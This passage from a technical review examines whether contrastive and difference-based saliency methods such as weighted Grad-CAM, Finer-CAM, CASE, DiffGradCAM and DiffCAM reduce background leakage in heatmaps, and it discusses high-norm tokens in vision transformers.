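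They recognised that the original patch test might favour methods that find the most conspicuous object, so they also tested explanations of the class with the second-highest probability. SGLRP was now the best method at every patch size, and Guided Grad-CAM fell behind CLRP. Covering the point that plain relevance propagation scored highest made the second class *more* likely, probably because that point was on the main object. This is better evidence of class sensitivity than the original test, though it may favour SGLRP a little because both the method and the test use the softmax probability.

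The localisation results are harder to interpret. SGLRP was the best of the relevance methods, and it overtook Guided Grad-CAM when at least 67% of the positive pixels remained. The stated formula seems to give the share of remaining pixels inside the box, but random points scored almost zero, which is implausible under that formula because ImageNet objects are large. Perhaps an image counted as a hit only if all its remaining pixels were inside the box, which would again favour small heatmaps.

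In a photograph labelled "spider web", SGLRP removed almost all the score from the spider. Iwana and colleagues present this as a success, which it is if the goal is to outline the web. But a spider is good evidence of a web, and if the network used that evidence, the heatmap doesn't show this. SGLRP also did badly when the target filled the whole image or was only a minor part of it, such as chocolate sauce on a dessert.

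### Later comparisons

In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) independently repeated the VOC07 pointing game and reported each method's accuracy at its best layer. The table gives these accuracies in per cent for all images and for the difficult ones.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation backpropagation | 84.5 / 71.5 | 77.5 / 57.8 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 90.7 / 82.2 | 82.1 / 67.0 |
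| Grad-CAM | 90.3 / 82.3 | 86.6 / 74.0 |
| Activation times gradient | 90.2 / 81.9 | 86.4 / 74.5 |

Subtraction does improve localisation, but the two single-class methods listed at the bottom do about as well as the subtraction methods on ResNet-50 and clearly better on VGG16. "Activation times gradient" uses the same formula as HiResCAM. Much of the benefit of subtraction therefore seems to come from correcting a weakness in the positive-only rule that these single-class methods don't have.

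Rebuffi and colleagues also measured the correlation between VGG16 heatmaps for the most and least probable classes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The correlation was close to 1 for plain excitation backpropagation, while the contrastive form came closest to 0 of all the methods. This confirms that subtraction makes the heatmap depend on the class, but it doesn't show that the score falls in the right place.

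Li and colleagues tested this more directly with their pasted objects, comparing a network trained to name the object with one trained to name the scene. Of five backpropagation methods, contrastive excitation backpropagation showed the largest difference between the two networks in the share of score on the object, which is the desired result. But the object is irrelevant to the scene network's task, and for that network the method still scored the object's area higher than the same area without the object in 20.3% of cases on ResNet-50 and 28.3% on VGG16. These were the worst results of the five methods, though still better than chance.

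In their pointing game, too, the contrastive form was much weaker than Grad-CAM on VGG16. Li and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the network's three fully connected layers. Sixt and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. The contrast enters only at the top layer, and each positive-only layer below it makes the classes more alike again. But in the tests by Rebuffi and colleagues, subtraction helped VGG16 almost as much on the difficult images (9.2 points) as it helped ResNet-50 (10.7 points), and most of VGG16's disadvantage was already present before the subtraction.

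Newer work suggests that class insensitivity extends beyond these older propagation rules. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) found, across several convolutional networks and datasets, that many widely used methods produce nearly identical heatmaps for competing classes. It proposes another contrastive method, meant to isolate the features that distinguish the predicted class.

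## Class activation maps built from logit differences

In class activation maps, positive and negative weights can cancel, so the maps lack the main weakness that contrastive backpropagation corrected. If subtraction improves them too, most of the improvement should come from removing responses that the classes really share.

Four methods use this idea. Wang and Wang apply the weighted contrast to Grad-CAM. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts part of a similar class's logit from the target's. CASE, by Williamson and colleagues, removes what the target's gradient shares with the gradients of easily confused classes. DiffGradCAM, by Piland and colleagues, subtracts the mean of the rival classes' logits, the largest of them, or a weighted combination. The similarly named *DiffCAM* (2025) instead compares an image with reference images.

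| Method | What it removes from the target | Main measures | Score on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted contrastive Grad-CAM | All rival logits, weighted by probability | Relative probability of the top two classes after blurring | Not measured |
| Finer-CAM | 0.6 times a similar class's logit, averaged over three classes | Loss of the target's lead after masking; share of score inside a box | Measured on three datasets |
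| CASE | The gradient component shared with confused classes | Overlap between two classes' heatmaps; confidence drop | Not measured |
| DiffGradCAM | Mean, strongest or weighted rival logit | Squared difference from Grad-CAM | Not measured |

The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) covers 57 papers and calls evaluation in this field fragmented because studies measure faithfulness and localization under different protocols. The results below therefore can't be used to rank the four methods, and only the Finer-CAM results measure background leakage directly.

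### Weighted contrastive Grad-CAM

Wang and Wang fine-tuned VGG-16 and AlexNet on five collections of similar classes: 200 kinds of bird, 100 of aircraft, 101 of food, 102 of flower and 196 of car. They computed Grad-CAM from the softmax probability, which gives the weighted contrast in one backward pass. They left out the final ReLU, so the heatmaps kept their negative scores.

Their main test, on VGG-16, used only photographs in which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, they kept the pixels with positive scores and blurred the rest, then did the same with the negative pixels. They repeated the test with zeros and with average colours in place of the blur. After each edit, they measured the class's probability relative to the other one. For the most probable class this is

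$$\bar p_1 = \frac{\exp(y^1)}{\exp(y^1)+\exp(y^2)}.$$

For a contrastive heatmap, this number should rise when the positive pixels remain and fall when the negative pixels remain. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test on the bird photographs with their own code. The table gives both sets of results for blurring.

| Explained class and study | Unedited image | Positive pixels kept: Grad-CAM | Positive pixels kept: weighted | Negative pixels kept: Grad-CAM | Negative pixels kept: weighted |
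|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable, original | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.440 | 0.248 |
| Most probable, reproduction | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second, original | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Second, reproduction | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The benefit is clearest for the second class. Keeping the positive pixels of its ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap still left the other class with a higher score, because many of those pixels also supported the other class. With the weighted heatmap, the second class scored clearly higher.

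This is good evidence that the weighted heatmap separates the two classes, but not that it reduces background leakage. The relative probability depends only on $y^1 - y^2$. If a patch of water raises both logits equally, blurring it doesn't change the result, so leaving the water out doesn't improve a heatmap's score. Subtraction should cancel this kind of background. If the water favours one class, highlighting it improves the score.

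Eriksson and colleagues add that the results are unsurprising, because a heatmap computed from the probability should be better at changing the probability than one computed from the logit. Wang and Wang concluded that explanations of the logit localise better, while explanations of the probability focus more on the contrast between classes. They did not report a location score, so this is an impression, but it gives no reason to expect less leakage from the weighted version.

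### Similar numbers but different pictures

Unlike the original study, the reproduction by Eriksson and colleagues blurred the same number of pixels for both methods, so neither could gain by marking a larger area. The numbers stayed similar. They also repeated the experiment that made small changes to ImageNet photographs along each method's gradient. Again, the weighted contrast raised the probability and accuracy, while the ordinary gradient mainly raised the logit. The original authors told them that the changes in the original experiment were three times as large as the paper stated.

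Eriksson and colleagues could not make their heatmaps look like the published ones. The original paper does not explain how scores were turned into colours. They used a blue-to-red scale centred on zero and picked photographs at random from those that met the probability threshold in their network, which the photographs in the original figure did not.

In an appendix, Wang and Wang claimed that non-contrastive methods mark much larger positive areas than negative ones. Eriksson and colleagues found the opposite for Grad-CAM in every photograph they selected. They suspect the two papers displayed the scores differently, but they couldn't confirm this without the original procedure.

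The networks may also have contributed. Adding the same term to every logit can turn a positive area of a Grad-CAM heatmap negative without changing any probability. Two networks could therefore make the same predictions but produce heatmaps that are positive in different areas.

This is a serious problem for judgements by eye. A reader who compares the red areas in the two papers may be comparing colour scales or arbitrary offsets in the logits rather than how much each method relies on the background. Even a side-by-side figure within one paper is hard to interpret unless the authors state which colour represents zero. The blurring test doesn't depend on colours, which may be why its results were easier to reproduce. But reproducing them does not support any claim about how clean the background looks.

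Eriksson and colleagues also examined the photographs that Wang and Wang had left out, in which the second class had a probability below 0.1. The top class's average probability was 0.985. When only the positive pixels were kept and the rest blurred, it was 0.981 for ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.979 for the weighted version. The two methods' heatmaps looked the same when the second class had a probability near zero. Keeping only the negative pixels gave 0.442 for ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.351 for the weighted version, so those pixels still differed somewhat.

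They attribute this to the rivals' heatmaps cancelling one another when no rival stands out, much as they do in the mean contrast. They also found that gradients tend to be larger for classes with higher logits, so the target's heatmap can be three to four times as strong as the others. The subtraction can still work when the network is highly confident. The duck network was about 99% confident, but "gull" held nearly all the remaining probability, so the weighted contrast still removed most of the water. If hundreds of classes had shared that remainder, much of the water could have stayed.

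Even among photographs with several likely classes, the weighted contrast did not always clear the background. In one bird photograph, the heatmap for the top class highlighted a few spots away from the bird. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the network may have used those spots, but they didn't test this by editing them. They present the highlighting as a benefit for people looking for errors.

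### Finer-CAM and the strength of the comparison

Zhang, Gu and colleagues argue that ordinary class activation maps explain the wrong quantity when classes are similar. The blue body of a blue grosbeak raises the logit for "blue grosbeak", but it also raises the logit for "grandala", another blue bird. Finer-CAM therefore explains $y^c - \gamma y^d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ is the comparison strength. With $T$ similar classes $d_1,\dots,d_T$, the Grad-CAM version is

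$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_k \left(\alpha^c_k - \gamma\,\alpha^{d_t}_k\right) A^k\right).$$

A strength of 0 gives ordinary Grad-CAM, and a strength of 1 gives the full difference. The defaults are a strength of 0.6 and three similar classes. At this strength, a background score that the target and the similar classes share equally falls to 40% of its original value instead of canceling.

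The table shows the effect of the setting on the duck network. It lists the scores for the head, body and water, followed by the share of the positive score that falls on the duck.

| Strength $\gamma$ | Gull as the rival | Share on duck | Songbird as the rival | Share on duck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 3, 2 | 83% | 7, 3, 2 | 83% |
| 0.6 | 5.5, 1.2, 0.8 | 89% | 4.6, 1.2, 3.2 | 64% |
| 1 | 4.5, 0, 0 | 100% | 3, 0, 4 | 43% |
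| 2 | 2, −3, −2 | 100% | −1, −3, 6 | 0% |

A moderate strength keeps some of the duck's body, which full subtraction would erase. In Zhang, Gu and colleagues' photographs, too, the heatmaps highlighted the whole object at low strengths and small details at high strengths. With songbird as the rival class, a higher strength also makes the water brighter.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues did not choose the default by measuring the background. They masked the highest-scoring 5% of pixels and measured how much of its lead the target lost over the most similar class:

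$$\mathrm{RD} = (p^c - p^c_*) - (p^d - p^d_*),$$

where the asterisk marks probabilities after masking. This relative drop was highest at a strength of 0.8 and fell slightly beyond it. The target's own drop in confidence followed a similar pattern, and they settled on 0.6 after considering both.

The choice of similar class also matters. Zhang, Gu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the classes' weight vectors in the last layer to show that many classes have a close relative. For each image, they tested the classifier's second-, third- and fourth-ranked classes as rivals. On a dataset of 525 bird species, the relative drop was 0.174 without a rival, 0.198 with the second-ranked class, 0.178 with the third and 0.174 with the fourth. Averaging over all three rivals gave 0.192. The researchers acknowledge that using the second-ranked class directly optimises the measure, since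 the measure compares the target with that class.

In one of the paper's examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the beach behind a bird and Finer-CAM largely did not. Zhang, Gu and colleagues say this works when the compared classes correlate with similar backgrounds, as "duck" and "gull" both do with water.

*Finer-CAM* also tested whether the heatmaps moved onto the object. It trained a linear classifier on each of two frozen image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and measured the share of heatmap score inside the object's bounding box. The table combines results from the paper and its supplement, with the ordinary method first and the Finer-CAM version second.

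| Encoder and method | Birds (CUB-200) | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Grad-CAM | 0.582 → 0.629 | 0.561 → 0.565 | 0.608 → 0.614 |
| CLIP, Layer-CAM | 0.625 → 0.682 | 0.581 → 0.592 | 0.662 → 0.664 |
| CLIP, ScoreCAM | 0.670 → 0.683 | 0.565 → 0.575 | 0.595 → 0.602 |
| DINOv2, Grad-CAM | 0.500 → 0.530 | 0.619 → 0.632 | 0.561 → 0.586 |
| DINOv2, Layer-CAM | 0.682 → 0.729 | 0.618 → 0.647 | 0.729 → 0.749 |
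| DINOv2, ScoreCAM | 0.630 → 0.640 | 0.579 → 0.586 | 0.611 → 0.653 |

The share inside the box rose in all 18 comparisons, but the gains were small. For Grad-CAM with CLIP, the share outside the box fell from 41.8% to 37.1% for birds and from 43.9% to 43.5% for cars. The largest improvement, for Layer-CAM on birds with CLIP, removed about 15% of the share outside the box.

These figures are for the default strength, so they don't show how much leakage the full difference would remove. They also count any background inside the box as part of the object. On the standard deletion test, which removes pixels in order of their score and tracks the target's confidence, Finer-CAM hardly differed from the ordinary methods. With CLIP and Grad-CAM, for example, both versions scored 0.024 on CUB-200 and on the cars.

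The supplement shows photographs with some of the worst leakage, where Grad-CAM highlighted large areas away from the object and Finer-CAM did no better. This often happened when the classifier gave the wrong answer, and the CLIP classifier was right for only 58.4% of the CUB-200 images.

The locations of the scores may be unreliable here. The CLIP encoder is a vision transformer, in which any patch of the image can draw on any other from the first layer. When Eriksson and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a vision transformer trained on food photographs, most of the heatmaps seemed unrelated to the picture. Bright background in a vision transformer's heatmap may represent evidence from the object, and subtraction can't correct that error.

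Finer-CAM subtracts the channel weights before applying the ReLU. Zhang, Gu and colleagues also tried subtracting finished heatmaps, after the ReLU had removed the negative scores. In their example, the resulting heatmap had a noisy background, while Finer-CAM's background was clean.

### CASE and its test of class sensitivity

CASE does not use a fixed comparison strength. It starts with the classifier's errors on a separate set of images and finds the classes it most often confuses with the target. Three such classes are usually enough. CASE averages their gradients to get $\bar g$ and removes the part of the target gradient $g_c$ that points along this average:

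$$g_c^{\perp} = g_c - \frac{\langle g_c, \bar g\rangle}{\|\bar g\|^2}\,\bar g.$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The published formula also adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. CASE then multiplies the remaining gradient by the activations, sums the result over the feature maps and applies a ReLU.

In the duck network, the weights for beak, feathers and water are (2, 1, 1) for "duck" and (0.5, 1, 1) for "gull". CASE multiplies the gull's weights by the fraction in the formula, $3/2.25$ or about 1.33, and subtracts them from the duck's, which leaves about 1.33, −0.33 and −0.33. Feathers and water now have negative weights for "duck", even though they support both classes equally, and after the ReLU only the head remains. If "songbird" is the rival, the water's share of the heatmap grows from 17% to 38%, so CASE can also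 make the background more prominent.

In a two-class network whose class weights are exact negatives of each other, the target class's gradient lies entirely along the rival's. CASE therefore removes the whole target gradient and leaves a blank heatmap, whereas ordinary subtraction would double every score.

Williamson and colleagues designed a test of whether a heatmap changes with the class. For each image, they computed heatmaps for the two most probable classes, selected the highest-scoring 5% of pixels in each, and calculated the proportion of these pixels that the two heatmaps shared. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50%. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and dataset and kept those that the network classified correctly. The table gives p-values for networks trained on ImageNet, and a value below 0.05 is a pass.

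| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| ScoreCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| Layer-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| AblationCAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

CASE was the only method to pass on all four networks, but the standard is lenient. Two unrelated selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by only about 5% on average, and with hundreds of images, a median overlap slightly below 50% could produce a very small p-value. The table therefore shows which methods meet the threshold but not how different their heatmaps are.

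The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of method. Every method passed on DenseNet at the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 feature maps were active per class on average. In the standard DenseNet-201, this layer produces only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that go into the final pooling step. At the normalisation layer just before pooling, which includes all of them, only CASE and ScoreCAM passed. The other methods therefore passed only when their heatmaps left out most of the feature maps the network uses to classify.

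Williamson and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured the fall in the predicted class's confidence. CASE did not differ significantly from Grad-CAM on any network; for instance, the average falls were 0.141 and 0.136 on ResNet, and 0.132 and 0.133 on VGG. Layer-CAM and ScoreCAM did significantly better than CASE on VGG, with average falls of 0.154 and 0.147.

Neither experiment used object locations, so a method could pass the overlap test by highlighting the water for one class and the sky for another. Williamson and colleagues note that highlighting broadly active or background regions may produce a larger drop in confidence. CASE makes the heatmaps depend more on the class, but there is no evidence that it reduces leakage.

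### DiffGradCAM on ordinary networks

Piland and colleagues compared DiffGradCAM with Grad-CAM on four standard ImageNet networks, using 5,000 validation photographs, five from each class. They rescaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1, then averaged the squared difference between the two methods' heatmaps over the pixels. Their log-sum-exp version is listed below as the weighted rival because the two give the same weights.

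| Rival | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Strongest | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Weighted | 0.062 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.006 |

Subtracting the mean logit of the rival classes left the heatmaps almost unchanged, as expected when the classes' weights sum to about zero. Subtracting the strongest rival's logit changed them considerably, with a mean squared difference of 0.086. This corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of 0.29, or nearly a third of the full colour range. The effect varied widely between photographs, with standard deviations about as large as the averages.

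Piland and colleagues want a replacement for Grad-CAM that gives the same heatmap for an ordinary network, so they count closeness to Grad-CAM as success and recommend the mean rival. That closeness is discouraging for someone who wants to remove background leakage, because if Grad-CAM assigns score to the grass, the mean version does too.

The larger changes from subtracting the strongest rival class aren't evidence of less leakage either, because the measure doesn't show whether the score moved from the grass to the horse or the other way round. Rescaling may also exaggerate the change if the subtraction removes a heatmap's brightest point.

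These results limit what we can conclude from Eriksson and colleagues' finding about confident predictions. Piland and colleagues did not select photographs with a strong second class, and the weighted rival still changed the heatmaps substantially on three of the four networks, though only a little on ConvNeXt. Perhaps ConvNeXt spreads the remaining probability over more classes, but Piland and colleagues don't report whether it does.

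The effect of the subtraction also depends on the heatmap method. With Grad-CAM++, the strongest rival produced differences of only 0.003 to 0.007 on DenseNet, ResNet and Inception, compared with 0.085 to 0.094 with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ discards negative derivatives when it computes the channel weights, which probably makes its heatmaps depend less on the class being explained.

The paper also reports that the mean versions are generally harder to mislead when someone has deliberately manipulated the network.

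### Training a separate branch for the heatmap

In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) start from the same ambiguity in the logits but do not subtract anything. They treat changes in a heatmap's brightness and reversals of its sign as two separate distortions, though adding the same term to every logit can cause both.

Their remedy is a second classifier that shares the network's feature maps. They copy the design of the network's final layers, give the copy new weights, and train it to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each class. Each answer passes through a sigmoid,

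$$s^c = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\tilde y^c)},$$

where $\tilde y^c$ is the new logit. Adding ten to every new logit would change every answer, so the training fixes each logit's level. The original network still names the class, and its weights don't change. The heatmap comes from the new branch, after setting negative channel weights to zero.

Oh and Noh tested localisation on ImageNet by drawing a box around the bright region, and counted a hit when this box and the annotated box had an intersection over union of at least 0.5. The table gives the percentage of hits when the method receives the correct class. It includes a comparison from an appendix to *Beyond Softmax* in which they kept the negative channel weights.

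| Network and method | Original network | Sigmoid branch, negative weights kept | Sigmoid branch, negative weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 59.5 | 53.9 | 59.6 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 49.0 | 56.9 | 59.4 |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 60.8 | 50.2 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 55.3 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| InceptionV3, CAM | 57.7 | – | 60.1 |
| InceptionV3, Grad-CAM | 46.4 | – | 45.2 |

Localisation accuracy improved most for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, by 10.4 percentage points. When a hit also required the network to name the right class, accuracy for that combination rose from 37.0% to 44.7%. Grad-CAM became slightly worse on the other two networks. For CAM, the new branch made localisation worse until Oh and Noh set the negative weights to zero. They did not try this on the original network, so it isn't clear how much of CAM's improvement required the new branch.

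The box test also rewards heatmaps that cover more of the object, so a higher hit rate doesn't necessarily mean less background. Oh and Noh show examples in which the new heatmaps extend from a distinctive part to the whole object, whereas difference heatmaps tend to narrow from the whole object to a distinctive part. Their test on OpenImages is more informative about the background because it uses exact object masks to check whether pixels on the object score higher than those outside. On this test, CAM improved by 1.1 to 1.9 points. Grad-CAM improved by 1.3 points on VGG-16 but fell by 0.3 on ResNet-50 and 1.5 on InceptionV3.

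Fixing the level of each logit does not remove background that several classes share. Water helps to separate ducks and gulls from cars and chairs, so yes-or-no classifiers for both birds can be more accurate if they use it. Subtracting the gull logit from the duck logit could cancel the water's contribution to the duck heatmap, but training a separate branch would not. *Beyond Softmax* does not compare the branch with any of the subtraction methods.

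The branch also changes what the heatmap explains. The original network might rely on railway tracks to recognise a train, while the new branch relies more on the train itself. A heatmap from the new branch would then look better but hide the original network's reliance on the tracks. Subtracting logits avoids this problem because every logit comes from the network that made the prediction.

The new branch is also sensitive to how it is trained. Only one class is correct for each ImageNet photograph, so Oh and Noh give a "yes" example 999 times the weight of a "no" example. With equal weights, the hit rate for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 fell to 12.5%. The branch added 5% to 21% to training time, depending on the network, and producing a heatmap took 14% to 19% longer. Finer-CAM and DiffGradCAM need no further training.

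## Differences from reference images, other objects and other prompts

Finer-CAM and DiffGradCAM compare classes within one image. Other methods subtract the typical features of other images, the heatmaps of other detected objects, or the model's response to other text prompts. Each can cancel background only if both sides of the subtraction respond to it.

### DiffCAM and the choice of reference images

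*DiffCAM* computes the channel weights of a class activation map by comparing the image with a group of reference images. It averages each feature map over its cells, which gives a list of numbers $z$ for the target image and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ for the references, whose mean is $\mu$. It then looks for the weights $w$ that put the target far from the reference mean while keeping the references close together:

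$$J(w) = \frac{\big(w^\top (z-\mu)\big)^2}{\sum_{i}\big(w^\top (z_i-\mu)\big)^2}.$$

The best weights, apart from a scale factor, are

$$w^* = S^{-1}(z-\mu), \qquad S = \sum_i (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top,$$

where $S$ is $n$ times the covariance matrix of the references. If the features are uncorrelated, each weight is proportional to the target's difference from the reference mean, divided by the variance of that feature among the references. DiffCAM adds a small constant to the diagonal of $S$ to keep the inverse stable.

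The duck photograph shows how much the scores depend on the references. Its activations add up to 3 for beak, 4 for feathers and 2 for water. Suppose the references average 1 for beak and 4 for feathers, the variance of the beak feature is 1, and the features are uncorrelated. The table gives the scores for three groups of references that differ only in the water feature.

| Water in the references | Head | Body | Water |
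|---|---|---|---|
| 2 on average | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 in a quarter of the images, 0 in the rest | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 in half of the images, 0 in the rest | 6 | 0 | 12 |

The water cancels when the references contain as much of it as the target. In the other two groups the average is only 0.5, so the water stays bright. It is three times as bright in the last row as in the row above, because the amount of water varies less there and the same difference therefore counts as more unusual. If no reference contained any water, only the small constant would limit its weight.

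Matching the backgrounds does not always remove leakage, because features can be correlated. If beak and water each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.5, a target that exceeds the references by 1 in beak and matches them exactly in water gets weights of 1.33 for beak and 0.67 for water. The heatmap therefore highlights the water too. The same algebra gives suppressor variables large weights in a linear classifier.

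Examples in the supplement to *DiffCAM* fit this reasoning. For a photograph of a car, the heatmap highlighted a bridge when there was a single reference image, but highlighted the car when there was a larger group of references. For a picture of a terrier and a cow, the heatmap highlighted the cow when the reference was another breed of terrier.

For ImageNet, the method uses the 100 class averages most similar to the target image as its references. Parts of the object may therefore cancel along with the surroundings, as they do with a similar rival class. ResNet-50 has 2,048 final feature maps, but 100 averages can vary in at most 99 independent directions. In the remaining directions, only the added constant sets the scale of the weights, so its value may affect the heatmap considerably.

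*DiffCAM* tests how well heatmaps locate objects in 500 ImageNet photographs, each with a single box that covers less than half of the image. It reports intersection over union (IoU) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which measures, across all thresholds, how well the scores separate pixels inside the box from those outside.

| Method | ResNet-50, IoU | ResNet-50, AUPRC | Inception-v3, IoU | Inception-v3, AUPRC |
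|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.528 | 0.727 | 0.524 | 0.726 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.511 | 0.709 | 0.564 | 0.771 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.535 | 0.738 | 0.583 | 0.792 |
| DiffCAM | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.583 | 0.794 |

DiffCAM practically ties with Layer-CAM, which subtracts nothing. The paper does not measure the share of the score that falls inside the box, arguing that a method can raise this share by concentrating its score on a few pixels. That objection is fair, but it means that only example pictures support the claim that DiffCAM excludes "noisy backgrounds".

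The gains were clearer on chest X-rays, where the network had to recognise a disease and annotators had marked the affected area. For pneumonia, DiffCAM's AUPRC was 0.492 and Grad-CAM's was 0.467. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the scores were 0.093 and 0.076, though every method scored very low on this disease. Chest X-rays all show the same anatomy in roughly the same position, so images of healthy patients may be unusually good references.

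DiffCAM never uses the weights of the final classifier, so its heatmap didn't change when the researchers replaced them with random ones. The researchers present this as an advantage, since it allows DiffCAM to explain networks that have no classes. But it is another limitation for anyone who wants to explain a prediction. A dark patch of water in the heatmap shows only that the water is ordinary for the reference group, and the classifier might still depend on it.

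### Subtracting the heatmaps of other objects

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names the object. A heatmap can explain one box at a time, but the heatmap for one cow often spills onto the cow beside it. *Explaining Object Detection Through Difference Map* (Xia, Zhao and Chan, 2025) subtracts the other objects' heatmaps to remove this overlap.

They start from ODAM, an existing method that multiplies each activation by its own derivative, as HiResCAM does. It makes separate heatmaps for the object's class score and for the four coordinates of its box, takes the largest of the five values at each location, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. If $H_i$ is the heatmap for object $i$, the difference map is

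$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(H_i - \max_{n \ne i} H_n\big).$$

A location stays bright in an object's difference map only if it matters more to that object than to every other detected object, relative to each heatmap's own peak. Xia and colleagues show examples from four detectors: FCOS, Faster R-CNN, and the transformer-based DETR and PVT. In a picture of a person on a horse, the rider's legs mattered about equally to Faster R-CNN's detections of the rider and the horse, so they disappeared from the rider's difference map even though the detector had used them to find the rider.

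The effect was measured only on FCOS, using COCO photographs with several detected objects. The measurements used the deletion test and its reverse, which adds pixels to a blank image. The table gives the area under each resulting confidence curve before and after the subtraction.

| Base method | Target, removing (lower is better) | Target, adding (higher is better) | Others, removing (higher is better) | Others, adding (lower is better) |
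|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 94.9 → 93.8 | 9.4 → 7.8 | 89.5 → 91.0 | 7.2 → 6.0 |
| SSGrad-CAM | 64.9 → 65.2 | 25.7 → 26.3 | 95.0 → 95.7 | 2.7 → 3.1 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 60.8 → 61.4 | 26.9 → 37.2 | 96.3 → 98.4 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| ODAM | 61.3 → 60.7 | 46.1 → 44.3 | 96.1 → 99.0 | 3.1 → 1.6 |

SSGrad-CAM and its successor are versions of Grad-CAM adapted to detectors. The results for the other objects improved in seven of eight comparisons, so the subtraction makes the highlighted pixels more specific to the target. For the target, four results improved and four got worse. With ODAM, the difference map also leaves out a smoothing step, which may account for some of the change.

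These figures provide little evidence about plain background. A heatmap that highlighted only empty sky would do almost perfectly in the two columns for other objects, because removing or adding sky would hardly affect them. It would do badly in the target columns, where the results are mixed.

The subtraction should still darken some of the background, for two reasons. A patch of road that matters equally to two cars should cancel out. Random noise should also shrink, because the formula subtracts the largest of the other heatmaps' scores at each location. If five objects have equally noisy, independent heatmaps, the target's score is the highest at only one background location in five, and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. This may be why the subtraction visibly cleaned up the heatmap from D-RISE, a random masking method for detectors, in one of the examples. But some of the road's score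 will remain if the road matters more to the target than to the other objects, and a picture with a single object has no other heatmap to subtract.

### Why vision transformers respond to empty background

A vision transformer's heatmap may be very bright over a patch of empty sky for reasons that have little to do with the sky. The network cuts the image into patches and represents each as a token, which is a list of numbers. In every layer, attention determines how much information each token takes from each of the others. An extra class token usually summarizes the whole image, and researchers often use its attention to the patches as a heatmap.

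Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found isolated bright spots in these heatmaps, often on uniform background. The tokens at these spots were vectors with unusually large norms, or lengths. In the largest version of DINOv2, about 2.4% of the tokens had norms roughly ten times those of the rest. These tokens were at patches that closely resembled their neighbours, where the network could discard local detail without losing much information.

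To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers identified the right type of aircraft in 17.1% of test photographs from an ordinary token, 79.1% from a high-norm token and 87.3% from the class token. High-norm tokens were much less useful than ordinary tokens for predicting their own position or the pixels of their own patch. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image. A bright spot on the sky can therefore represent evidence from the aircraft, which is a more extreme form of the displacement that wide receptive fields cause in convolutional networks.

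To fix this, they trained the networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The high norms moved to the registers, and the spots disappeared. They then ran LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels, on the networks' features. With registers, the share of VOC 2007 images in which LOST located an object correctly rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III, a network trained on class labels. For OpenCLIP, a network trained on images with captions, the share fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

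#### What is known about the cause

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high norms in one OpenCLIP network to fewer than ten units in its sixth layer. By copying these units' highest activations to other positions and setting them to zero elsewhere, they could move the bright spots anywhere in the image, even into a heart shape. Moving the spots into an extra token outside the image left the network's ImageNet accuracy unchanged, without any retraining. Switching the units off reduced accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs the stored information, but it can be stored outside the image instead of in background areas such as the sky.

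With the extra token, OpenCLIP's attention maps overlapped more with the objects (mean intersection over union rose from 34.7% to 40.0%), but their pixel accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. DINOv2's overlap rose by only 0.6 points. A separately trained DINOv2 with registers had less overlap than the original, 33.9% against 38.3%, even though its maps look cleaner.

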